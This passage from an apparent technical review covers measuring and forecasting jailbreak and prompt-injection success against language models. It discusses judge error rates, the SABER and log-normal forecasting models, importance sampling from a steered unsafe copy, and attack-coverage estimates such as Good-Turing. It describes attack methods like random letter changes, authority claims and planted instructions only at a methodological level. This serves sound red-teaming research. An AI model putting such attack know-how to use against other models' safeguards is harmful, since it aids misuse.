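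Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both but makes a different mix of errors on each. The expected measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%. They also cite a reported case in which two judges often labelled a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

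Sending flagged responses to a second judge can remove many false successes. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for 1,000 attempts, of which 50 really succeed. A simple pattern-matching judge flags 45 of those and 285 harmless responses, so about 14% of its flags are correct. Passing these to a second judge that flags 85% of the real successes and 10% of the harmless responses raises this to 57%, but reduces the number of real successes found from 45 to about 38. The calculation assumes that the judges make independent errors. If both judges are the same model with different prompts, they may make the same mistakes, and the second would then add little.

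If a judge misses some successful attacks, a run with no flagged successes gives a weaker bound on the true success rate. When the judge flags nothing in twenty responses, the 13.9% bound applies to the rate of flagged successes, and the tester has to divide it by the judge's true positive rate. The version of Llama Guard that Chao and colleagues tested missed 47% of jailbreaks, so with that judge the true success rate could be as high as 26% even after twenty unflagged responses.

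In the worst case, a judge that reports no failures gives no evidence that there were none. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of conversations, a language model often described problems in its notes, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, which suggests why it missed the defects.

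Some responses can't be judged, perhaps because the provider blocked them or an error cut them short. Noumi and colleagues found that testing software often records these as failed attacks. They argue that this hides real successes, because a response that trips a block is more likely to have been harmful. If five of twenty responses can't be judged and the other fifteen are failed attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is 18.1% based on those fifteen alone. Counting all five as successes raises it to about 46%.

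### Eight judges, one set of responses

A judge can also apply a different definition of success from the tester's. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

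They then ran eight automatic judges on identical responses from two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For the GCG attack, one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 successes, a rate of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Across the judges and models, the measured rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The paper gives enough detail to calculate how four of the judges performed against the human labels.

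| Judge | Real successes missed, of 48 | Wrongly flagged, of 992 | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |

All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, almost all of them unsuccessful attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes.

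The choice of judge could reverse a comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier had missed many fake news stories and reviews from Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation had flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The threshold for success also affected the results of one judge, which scored responses from 1 to 5. Its success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 did.

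Wan and colleagues treat the human labels as a reference point, not the truth, because one person assigned them using one definition of success. That definition was stricter for some topics than others. A response that complied with a request for hacking instructions counted as a success even if the steps wouldn't work, but a fake news story had to be capable of causing harm.

### Why small tests can use human review

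In a large test, a tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct the measured rate with a standard formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges:

$$\hat{\alpha}=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors doesn't work well with twenty responses. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a test with no flags gives a corrected rate of −5.9%, which is impossible. One flag gives exactly zero, even if the flagged response was a real success. The error rates also have to come from responses that people have labelled, and a small set of labels makes the correction unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative rates in three of four cases where one of the judge's error rates depended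 on only three labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor at telling successes from failures, because the correction divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which is then close to zero.

In a small test, a person can check the responses, which makes the correction unnecessary. The judge from the 15% example would flag about one response in a test of twenty, on average. Reviewing all twenty at five minutes each would take less than two hours. The same judge would flag about 930 of the 15,900 responses in Feng and colleagues' main experiment, and checking only those would take about 78 hours.

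Reviewing every flagged response prevents false successes, which is enough if the tester only wants to prove that a failure exists. A tester who plans to report a clean run should also have someone read the responses the judge passed, because any missed successes would be among them. The reviewer needs to know the subject. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may not recognise a false claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

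## Predicting risk at large budgets from small ones

Measuring ASR@1,000 on the 159 HarmBench goals takes up to 159,000 calls to the target. A tester who has made ten or a hundred attempts per goal may want to forecast the figure instead. By then the tester has usually succeeded on the easy goals, so the forecast depends mostly on goals with few or no successes.

### How exponential curves average out to a power law

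If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a single goal is still unachieved after *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. The average over many goals often shrinks much more slowly, following a power law in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unachieved goals by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Their question came partly from a 2024 study in which Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to jailbreaks of several leading models of the time.

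In a hypothetical list of goals, half have a 10% success probability per attempt, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on.

| Attempts per goal | Chance that a goal with *p* = 1% is still unachieved | Share of the whole list still unachieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 8% |

Each tenfold increase in the query budget eliminates roughly one more group, which halves what remains. The exponent of this power law is 0.3, because 10^−0.3 is about one half.

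Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. If the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), the unachieved share falls as *k*^(−*b*) when the number of attempts *k* is large. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so the power law depends entirely on how many goals are nearly impossible. This explains an exception in the 2024 data. The unachieved share for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law because the attacks achieved every goal within the budget, so there were no nearly impossible goals to slow the decline.

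### SABER

Feng and colleagues use the same idea to make forecasts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}.$$

The parameter α controls how many goals lie close to zero, and a smaller α means more of them. The parameter β controls how quickly the density thins out towards 1. The expected share of goals still unachieved after *N* attempts is then

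$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation on the right, which holds for large *N*, is a power law with exponent α.

To estimate α and β, the tester makes *n* attempts at each goal and counts the successes, *k*ᵢ. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the observed rates *k*ᵢ/*n* would treat a goal with no successes in ten attempts as having a probability of exactly zero. SABER instead chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, by maximising

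$$\prod_i \frac{B(k_i+\alpha,\;n-k_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where *B* is the beta function. Ten failures then count as evidence that the probability is low, without fixing it at zero.

The forecast itself needs only α and the success rate the tester has already measured. Dividing the power law at *N* attempts by the power law at *n* attempts cancels the constant in front, which leaves Feng and colleagues' "anchored" formula:

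$$\text{predicted ASR@}N=1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose ASR@10 is 20% and α is 0.3. The share still unachieved is 80%, and (10/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.25, so about 20% of goals should survive 1,000 attempts. The predicted ASR@1,000 is therefore about 80%. Small changes in α matter a good deal:

| α | Predicted ASR@1,000 | With small-budget correction | Attempts needed for 90% |
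|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 66% | about 330,000 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 76% | about 10,000 |
| 0.4 | 87% | 82% | about 1,800 |

The third column uses Feng and colleagues' correction for the power law's inaccuracy at small budgets. The correction adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both *n* and *N*, with β set here to give an ASR@10 of 20%. The last column uses the uncorrected formula to estimate how many attempts would achieve 90% of the goals, and the estimates differ by a factor of about 180. Under Feng and colleagues' formulas, a small α means that risk grows slowly, although at one point they write that it means fast-growing risk.

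### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on twelve combinations of three attacks, two targets and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each goal, drew 100 of them at random, and used those to predict ASR@1,000. The comparison method put each goal's observed success rate into the one-goal formula, so its predicted success rate was zero for any goal with no observed successes.

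According to the abstract, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the comparison method. The introduction gives 1.25 for what appears to be the same result, and the discussion of a later figure gives 1.8. The twelve errors in the main results table average 1.66, so that is the number to use.

Some of the twelve forecasts were easy. ADV-LLM had achieved almost every goal against Llama-3.1-8B long before the thousandth attempt, so both methods predicted its results well. SABER's largest error was for random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges, where it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous than overestimating because it makes the target look safer than it is.

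They also checked whether the Beta distribution fitted the data, and nine of the twelve combinations passed their test. The other three showed signs of having more goals that almost always or almost never succeeded than the distribution could describe.

### Forecasting from ten attempts per goal

A hundred attempts per goal is far more than a few-query protocol allows. To see how a smaller budget would affect the estimates, Feng and colleagues simulated 159 goals from a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, then estimated both parameters from different numbers of attempts. The estimates varied much less with ten attempts per goal than with five, and with 50 they were almost as good as with 1,000. Because the simulated goals were drawn from a Beta distribution, this tests the effect of chance but not whether real goals follow that distribution.

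In the simulated case, their variance formula gives α a standard error of about 0.13 with five attempts per goal and 0.09 with ten. The standard error would still be about 0.04 with unlimited attempts, because the 159 goals are only a sample. With ten attempts per goal, the expected ASR@10 is 41% and the anchored forecast for 1,000 attempts is 91%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. That interval assumes that the Beta distribution is correct and the measured ASR@10 is exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

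Predictions are more reliable when they extrapolate less far. SABER predicted an ASR@50 of 93.05% against GPT-4.1-mini from ten attempts per goal with Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite harmful requests. The true figure was 93.3%. This was a favourable case because the attack had already achieved 84% of the goals by the twentieth attempt.

How a tester divides the budget also affects the forecast's accuracy. With a budget of 800 attempts, ten at each of 80 goals gave an average error of 3.0 points. Five at each of 159 goals gave 3.4, and twenty at each of 40 goals gave 3.5. These differences are small, but they suggest that a tester who wants a forecast shouldn't make only one attempt per goal or use the whole budget on a handful of goals.

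SABER isn't useful when no attempt succeeds, because the fit pushes α towards zero and predicts a success rate of zero at every budget. The tester has to use the upper bound for zero successes instead, which is much less reassuring.

After ten failures on a goal, a tester can't tell whether it is impossible or just very hard. The basic version of SABER assumes that every goal can be achieved with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which a fixed share of goals is impossible, but the tester would need far more attempts to estimate that share.

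### Does the exponent stay fixed?

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that success rates do not follow a power law. Biroli gives each goal a barrier, *E* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the success probability. The barrier is 4.6 when *p* is 1% and 6.9 when it is 0.1%. Biroli assumes that barriers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the success probabilities are log-normal.

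The two models disagree about the hardest goals. Under the Beta distribution, once *p* is small, each tenfold drop in *p* reduces the number of goals by the same factor. Under the log-normal distribution, that factor keeps growing, so extremely hard goals are rarer. The exponent of the curve then rises with the number of attempts instead of settling at α. For very large *N* it is roughly

$$\frac{\ln N-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

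Biroli derives the barriers from a model borrowed from physics. To produce a harmful response, the target has to get past one barrier that depends only on the goal and another that varies with each random change to the prompt. Raising the temperature makes only the second easier to get past. Five numbers describe the system: the average and spread of each barrier, and the correlation between the two.

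The model also covers attackers who sample several responses to each altered prompt. For a fixed number of queries, trying a new alteration is always at least as good as sampling another response to an old one. A tester who alters prompts at random and has twenty queries should therefore normally send twenty different versions, once each.

Biroli fitted the five numbers to five open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, but tested forecasts up to 10,000 attempts on only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 400 goals came from AdvBench. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which an outside attacker couldn't do. A smaller check on one model, using random changes to the letters instead, supported the same general form.

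To make these forecasts, Biroli fitted the model to 300 responses to each of 100 altered prompts per goal. That is 30,000 responses per goal, three times as many as in the 10,000-attempt test being forecast. The result is evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a tester can get the same accuracy from 100 calls.

Beyond 100 attempts, Biroli's forecasts of the share of unachieved goals were wrong by an average factor of 1.05 to 1.23, depending on the target and the judge. Forecasts from Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution were wrong by a factor of 1.26 to 1.95. These larger factors are compatible with SABER's small errors in percentage points. If 2% of goals are still unachieved and the forecast is 4%, the forecast is wrong by a factor of two, but the predicted success rate is only two percentage points too low.

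### What the evidence says so far

Biroli also measured the exponent directly at different budgets. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. The last row uses α = 0.7 and β = 200, which were picked afterwards to resemble the measurements.

| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
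| Biroli's model | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| A Beta distribution | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Biroli takes the steady rise as evidence against a power law, but the exponent under a Beta distribution also rises at first, roughly as α*N*/(*N* + β), before levelling off at α. The last row shows that such a curve can come close to the measurements up to 3,000 attempts. Biroli's model is still better supported, because its parameters came from data on at most 100 altered prompts per goal, whereas the Beta values were chosen with the measurements already known. The two models' predictions would differ clearly only at larger budgets, where the Beta exponent could never exceed 0.7.

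Feng and colleagues' own results also suggest, but don't establish, a rising exponent. For random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the success rates at 200 and 1,000 attempts imply an exponent of 0.51 over that range, compared with a fitted α of 0.37. The implied exponent was higher than the fitted one in all six combinations of attack and judge for GPT-4.1-mini. A rising exponent would also explain why SABER's forecasts tended to be too low. However, only about a dozen goals were left after 1,000 attempts in the random-letter case, so the gap there could be due to chance. The six combinations also share the same goals, so they aren't independent evidence.

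A short list of goals can also distort the end of the curve, because once only the hardest goal is left, the average follows that goal's exponential. Biroli argues that this explains a switch to exponential behaviour that Halder and colleagues reported earlier in 2026. With 400 goals and a lenient judge, the switch on Qwen2.5-3B came at only about 100 attempts.

That judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of responses as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same responses. Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand and estimated that 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's were correct. On the 20 hardest goals, only 2 of 97 responses flagged by Granite alone were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses to those goals. At that rate, almost any impossible goal would count as achieved within 300 attempts, so at large budgets such a curve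 reflects the judge's errors more than the target's behaviour.

Data on thousands of goals, with tens of thousands of attempts at each, could settle the dispute if people checked the apparent successes on the hardest goals. Researchers should then fit both models to the same small sample of responses and test them on the rest. Feng and colleagues already have 10,000 attempts per goal, which is enough for a useful first check. In the random-letter case, the fitted β is only about 2, so under a Beta distribution the exponent should level off near 0.37 within a few dozen attempts. If it kept rising between 100 and 10,000 attempts, that would be strong evidence against the Beta distribution, although 159 goals may be too few for a firm answer.

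With ten attempts per goal, chance is probably a bigger problem for a tester than the choice of model. Chance alone can move α by 0.1 in either direction, which changes the forecast for 1,000 attempts by around ten points.

### Forecasting the worst of many requests

SABER and Biroli's model predict what happens when an attacker makes more attempts at a known list of goals. A developer may also want to know how bad the worst request will be when thousands of people send untested requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

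They first estimate each test request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert each probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as *p* rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score is close to a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer requests.

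For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these two points, −ln *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%, far above any in the test.

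Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any one request among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now old. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off.

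The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one distribution to all the scores. Jones and colleagues call the simpler method log-normal, but it is not Biroli's model. It also concerns the easiest requests, so its poor results are not evidence about the dispute over the hardest goals.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a tester with access to token probabilities can calculate without sampling. A more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 responses per request and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst request's probability would exceed 50%. Sampling 100 responses to each of just 100 requests takes 10,000 calls.

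The forecasts can also help a tester choose an attacking model. One experiment compared a cheap model that could write many requests with an expensive one that could write fewer. The forecasts were right about which was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

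### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

Another approach is to measure rare success probabilities directly, but with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues do this with *importance sampling*. They alter the target so that it gives harmful responses more often, sample from the altered copy, and then correct for the alteration. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the copy produces response *x*, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original does, and *h*(*x*) is the judge's verdict, the estimate from *m* responses is

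$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,h(x_j).$$

A harmful response that the copy is 1,000 times more likely to produce than the original counts as a thousandth of a success. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful response that the original can.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe copy by collecting safe and unsafe examples, finding the average difference between the model's internal activity on the two sets, and adding that difference to its activity as it writes. If the copy differed too much from the original, a few responses would get almost all the weight and the estimate would be unreliable. They therefore mix in some of the original's predictions or switch back to the original after the first part of a response. They use a tenth of the requests to find the best settings.

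The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses, it could estimate a harmful-response probability of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one harmful response. Once the tester has a probability for each goal, they can use the one-goal formula to calculate ASR@k without assuming how the probabilities are distributed.

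Even so, 500 responses to each of StrongREJECT's 313 requests come to 156,500. The tester also needs to change the model's internal activity and calculate the exact probability of each response under both the original and the changed model. A company can do this with its own model, and anyone can with an open one, but a tester who only has access to a commercial chatbot can't.

### What the forecasts hold fixed

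A forecast applies only to the attacker, target, judge and goals that produced its data. Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of the chosen goals and test procedure. For random letter changes against Llama-3.1-8B, α was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other. The forecast also depends on the mix of goals. In Biroli's experiment with HarmBench goals, the average barrier under the lenient judge ranged from 2.6 to 3.8 across categories of harm, which corresponds to about a threefold difference in typical success probability.

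The forecasts are even less informative about an attacker who learns. SABER and Biroli's model both assume that an attempt's chance of success doesn't depend on earlier responses, and Biroli excludes revision attacks such as PAIR. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that attackers don't adapt and that future requests resemble the tested ones. Their experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, far less than the gap between a small test and the billions of requests that a popular model may receive.

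An attacker can make a good forecast irrelevant by switching to a different attack, even without learning from earlier attempts. SABER's forecast that ADV-LLM would achieve 74.3% of the goals against GPT-4.1-mini in 1,000 attempts was less than a percentage point too low. An attacker who switched to Jailbreak-R1 would have achieved 98.8% of them in 200 attempts.

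## What coverage means and how to estimate it

A red-teaming test's coverage can mean the share of listed attack techniques tried, the share of listed harms tested for, or the estimated share of failures already found. The same test can score 100% on one of these and very low on another.

### Three ways to spend twenty queries

Suppose a tester has a list of ten harms, a list of ten attack techniques and twenty queries.

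| How the tester uses the queries | Harms tried | Techniques tried | Pairs tried, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harm, with the same two techniques | 100% | 20% | 20 |
| One harm, with every technique twice | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Every harm and every technique twice, always in new pairs | 100% | 100% | 20 |

The last plan covers every item on both lists but leaves out 80 of the 100 pairs. It also uses each technique only twice, so a technique that works on one attempt in ten would have an 81% chance of failing both times.

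The estimated share of failures found can differ from the coverage of both lists. If the first plan produces six failures, all of the same type, the standard estimate, explained below, would be that the tester has found 100% of failures, even though the test used only a fifth of the techniques.

Some researchers count a category as covered only if an attack in it succeeds. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* for six kinds of misbehaviour, including data theft and misuse of tools. With the same query budget, their automated search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B and expert testers found 12. The 47 included at least one in every category, which counts as full coverage, but six would have been enough if each was in a different category. On this definition,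 a model that never fails has zero coverage however thoroughly someone tests it. Testers should therefore record what they tried separately from what succeeded.

### An audit of public benchmarks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) measured how fully public benchmarks cover the known range of attacks. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, then merged different names for the same attack (GCG alone had 29), which reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks. They sorted these into a taxonomy with 507 "leaves", its most specific categories. No attack in the papers matched 106 of the leaves, which the researchers had added from other security literature or by reasoning about possible threats.

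They then placed every leaf in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's aims, and the six columns are the defences an attack gets past. For example, disguising a request gets past input filters, while instructions planted in a web page exploit an agent's failure to separate data from commands. The table gives the number of leaves in each cell, with bold marking the cells that at least one of three major benchmarks tests.

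| Attacker's aim | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images, audio or video | Planted instructions | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench covers the four bold cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents that read planted instructions, cover the other two. Together the three benchmarks cover 6 of 24 cells, or 25%. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

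Counting leaves instead gives a much higher figure. The bold cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, or about 80%, because the top row alone holds 74% of all leaves and HarmBench reaches most of it. Iyer and colleagues prefer the figure by cell, arguing that the leaf count mostly reflects what researchers have chosen to study and that a neglected attack isn't necessarily less dangerous. For instance, no benchmark tests any way of disrupting a service, although one published attack makes reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens as usual.

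Giving every cell equal weight is also a choice, since a cell with 125 leaves then counts the same as one with none. One of the six covered cells has no leaves. Two benchmarks test planted instructions that steal information, but the taxonomy has no leaf for them. Splitting or merging columns would also change the 25%. It is a firmer finding that the bottom row and the last column contain no tests, because regrouping the other cells would not fill them.

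Both figures overstate the benchmarks' coverage. HarmBench tests two of its four cells only partially, and leaving those out reduces coverage to 17% of cells and 55% of leaves. The 80% figure also counts every leaf in a cell as covered if a benchmark tests anything in that cell. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods, so it can match at most 18 of the 364 leaves in its four cells.

The sorting of attacks into grid cells has some error. When a second language model re-sorted 200 of the attacks, it put 80.5% of them in the same cell. The audit also leaves out private test suites, which may cover more cells.

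A tester with twenty queries could not try all 24 cells even once. But many cells won't matter for a particular product. For example, tool hijacking doesn't apply to a chatbot without tools. Removing those cells before the test gives a more useful denominator for coverage than the full grid.

### Technique coverage and success rates

A high success rate can hide low coverage. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or web page. It used a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and measured technique coverage as the share of these with at least one successful attack.

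Two search strategies were tested on AgentDojo's tasks, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target and up to 529 attempts per task. The first kept refining a single attack already known to be strong. It succeeded on 67.0% of tasks and used 20 of the 34 techniques. The second tried every sub-technique in turn and then refined the failures. It succeeded on 42.9% of tasks but used 31 techniques. Another attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded on 87.4% of tasks within 100 attempts and used 21 techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

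A developer who trained a model to resist only those attacks might leave it open to many others. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently missed some successful attacks that use this technique.

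The comparison favours the paper's own system, the sweep, because it searches with the same taxonomy that measures its coverage. The paper also compares the attackers at 98 successes each. At that point the sweep had used 22.9 techniques on average and the best rival 20.4. On a separate measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy, that rival did as well or better across all tasks. The sweep probably finds more varied attacks, but by a smaller margin than in the raw counts.

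Coverage measured by successes also depends on the target model. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the same sweep succeeded on only 6 of 97 tasks, using nine techniques. It tried the full list of sub-techniques on the tasks where nothing worked, so the low coverage reflects the model's resistance rather than a gap in the test.

One pass through the sub-techniques takes up to 133 attempts per task, including the initial attack. With twenty attempts on a task, a tester could try each of the six classes three times but couldn't try all 34 techniques.

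### Estimating what is still missing

Lists can't include attacks or failures that nobody has thought of. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the failures found so far to estimate the missing mass:

$$\text{estimated missing mass}=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Here *n* is the number of failures found, and *f*₁ is the number of *singletons*, the failure types seen exactly once. If ten failures include six singletons, the next failure has an estimated 60% chance of being a new type. If fifty failures include eight singletons, the estimate is 16%.

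This works because a failure picked at random from the ten has a type missing from the other nine only if it is a singleton, which has a probability of 6/10. The ratio is therefore correct on average for the missing mass after nine failures. It is slightly too high for the missing mass after ten, because the tenth failure may have revealed a new type.

The 16% is the estimated chance that the next failure, rather than the next query, will be of a new type. If the fifty failures came from 1,000 queries, 5% of queries failed, and the chance that the next query produces a new type of failure is about 5% × 16%, or 0.8%. A service that received a million similar queries on its first day could therefore expect about 8,000 failures of types that the test had not found.

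With few failures, the estimate is also very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), fifty failures give a margin of 74 percentage points either way. With ten failures, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee is useless. A 10-point margin would take about 2,600 failures. The formula must hold for every possible distribution of types, so typical errors will be smaller, but a difference between 16% and 25% after fifty failures still means little.

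### From software testing to user reports

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The paper treated each path an input could take through a program as a species, and the fuzzer as an ecologist collecting specimens.

In one example, a fuzzer called AFL ran for twelve hours on an image-processing library. It generated 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of which were taken by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. Because AFL had found no crashes, any crash would have to be on a new path, so Böhme used the same figure as an estimated ceiling on the chance that the next input would cause one. He divided by all inputs, so his figure corresponds to the 0.8% in the red-teaming example,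 not the 16%.

The share of types found is a different quantity from the missing mass. Böhme estimated it as

$$\frac{S}{S+\dfrac{n-1}{n}\cdot\dfrac{f_1^2}{2f_2}},$$

where *S* is the number of types found, *n* is the sample size and *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. With 70 such paths, the formula gave 77.6%. More than a fifth of the paths were apparently still missing, even though a new input had almost no chance of taking one of them, because the missing paths were so rare.

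The same gap can appear in red-teaming. Suppose 50 failures fall into 14 types, with eight seen once and four seen twice. The next failure has an estimated 84% chance of being of a known type, but the tester has found only about 64% of the types. The 84% is not very reassuring if one of the missing types is catastrophic.

The estimated total from Böhme's twelve-hour figures is about 6,370 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was therefore much too high even after tens of millions of inputs, perhaps because AFL uses earlier results to choose later inputs. Across six programs, Böhme found that such errors shrank with more inputs, but a test with only a few queries ends long before that could help.

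*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the ratio to defects that users report in a trial before release. The ratio is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the ratio averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass averaged 27.7%. But the ratio was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples, so a developer who relied on it as a ceiling would have been wrong nearly half the time.

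For a more dependable upper bound, a tester could use the confidence sequence from Li and colleagues. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a Good-Turing bound designed for a single check at a fixed sample size.

### Why red-teaming breaks the assumptions

To use any of these estimates, a tester must decide what counts as a type. Suppose the ten failures in the earlier example consist of one type seen four times and six singletons. If a reviewer decides that three of the singletons are the same trick in different words, three singletons remain and the estimate drops from 60% to 30%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes the same effect in its data, where counting paraphrases as separate items raises the estimate.

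Finer categories generally make coverage look worse. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used wearable-sensor data to measure the share of situations for which a system had too few examples. For the same recordings, that share rose as the number of kinds of situation increased from 14 to 44 to 78.

Li and colleagues suggest a definition useful to developers, which counts a failure as new if existing fixes would not address it. The missing mass is then the chance that the next failure will need a new fix. The tester should choose the definition before looking at the results, because it can greatly change the estimate.

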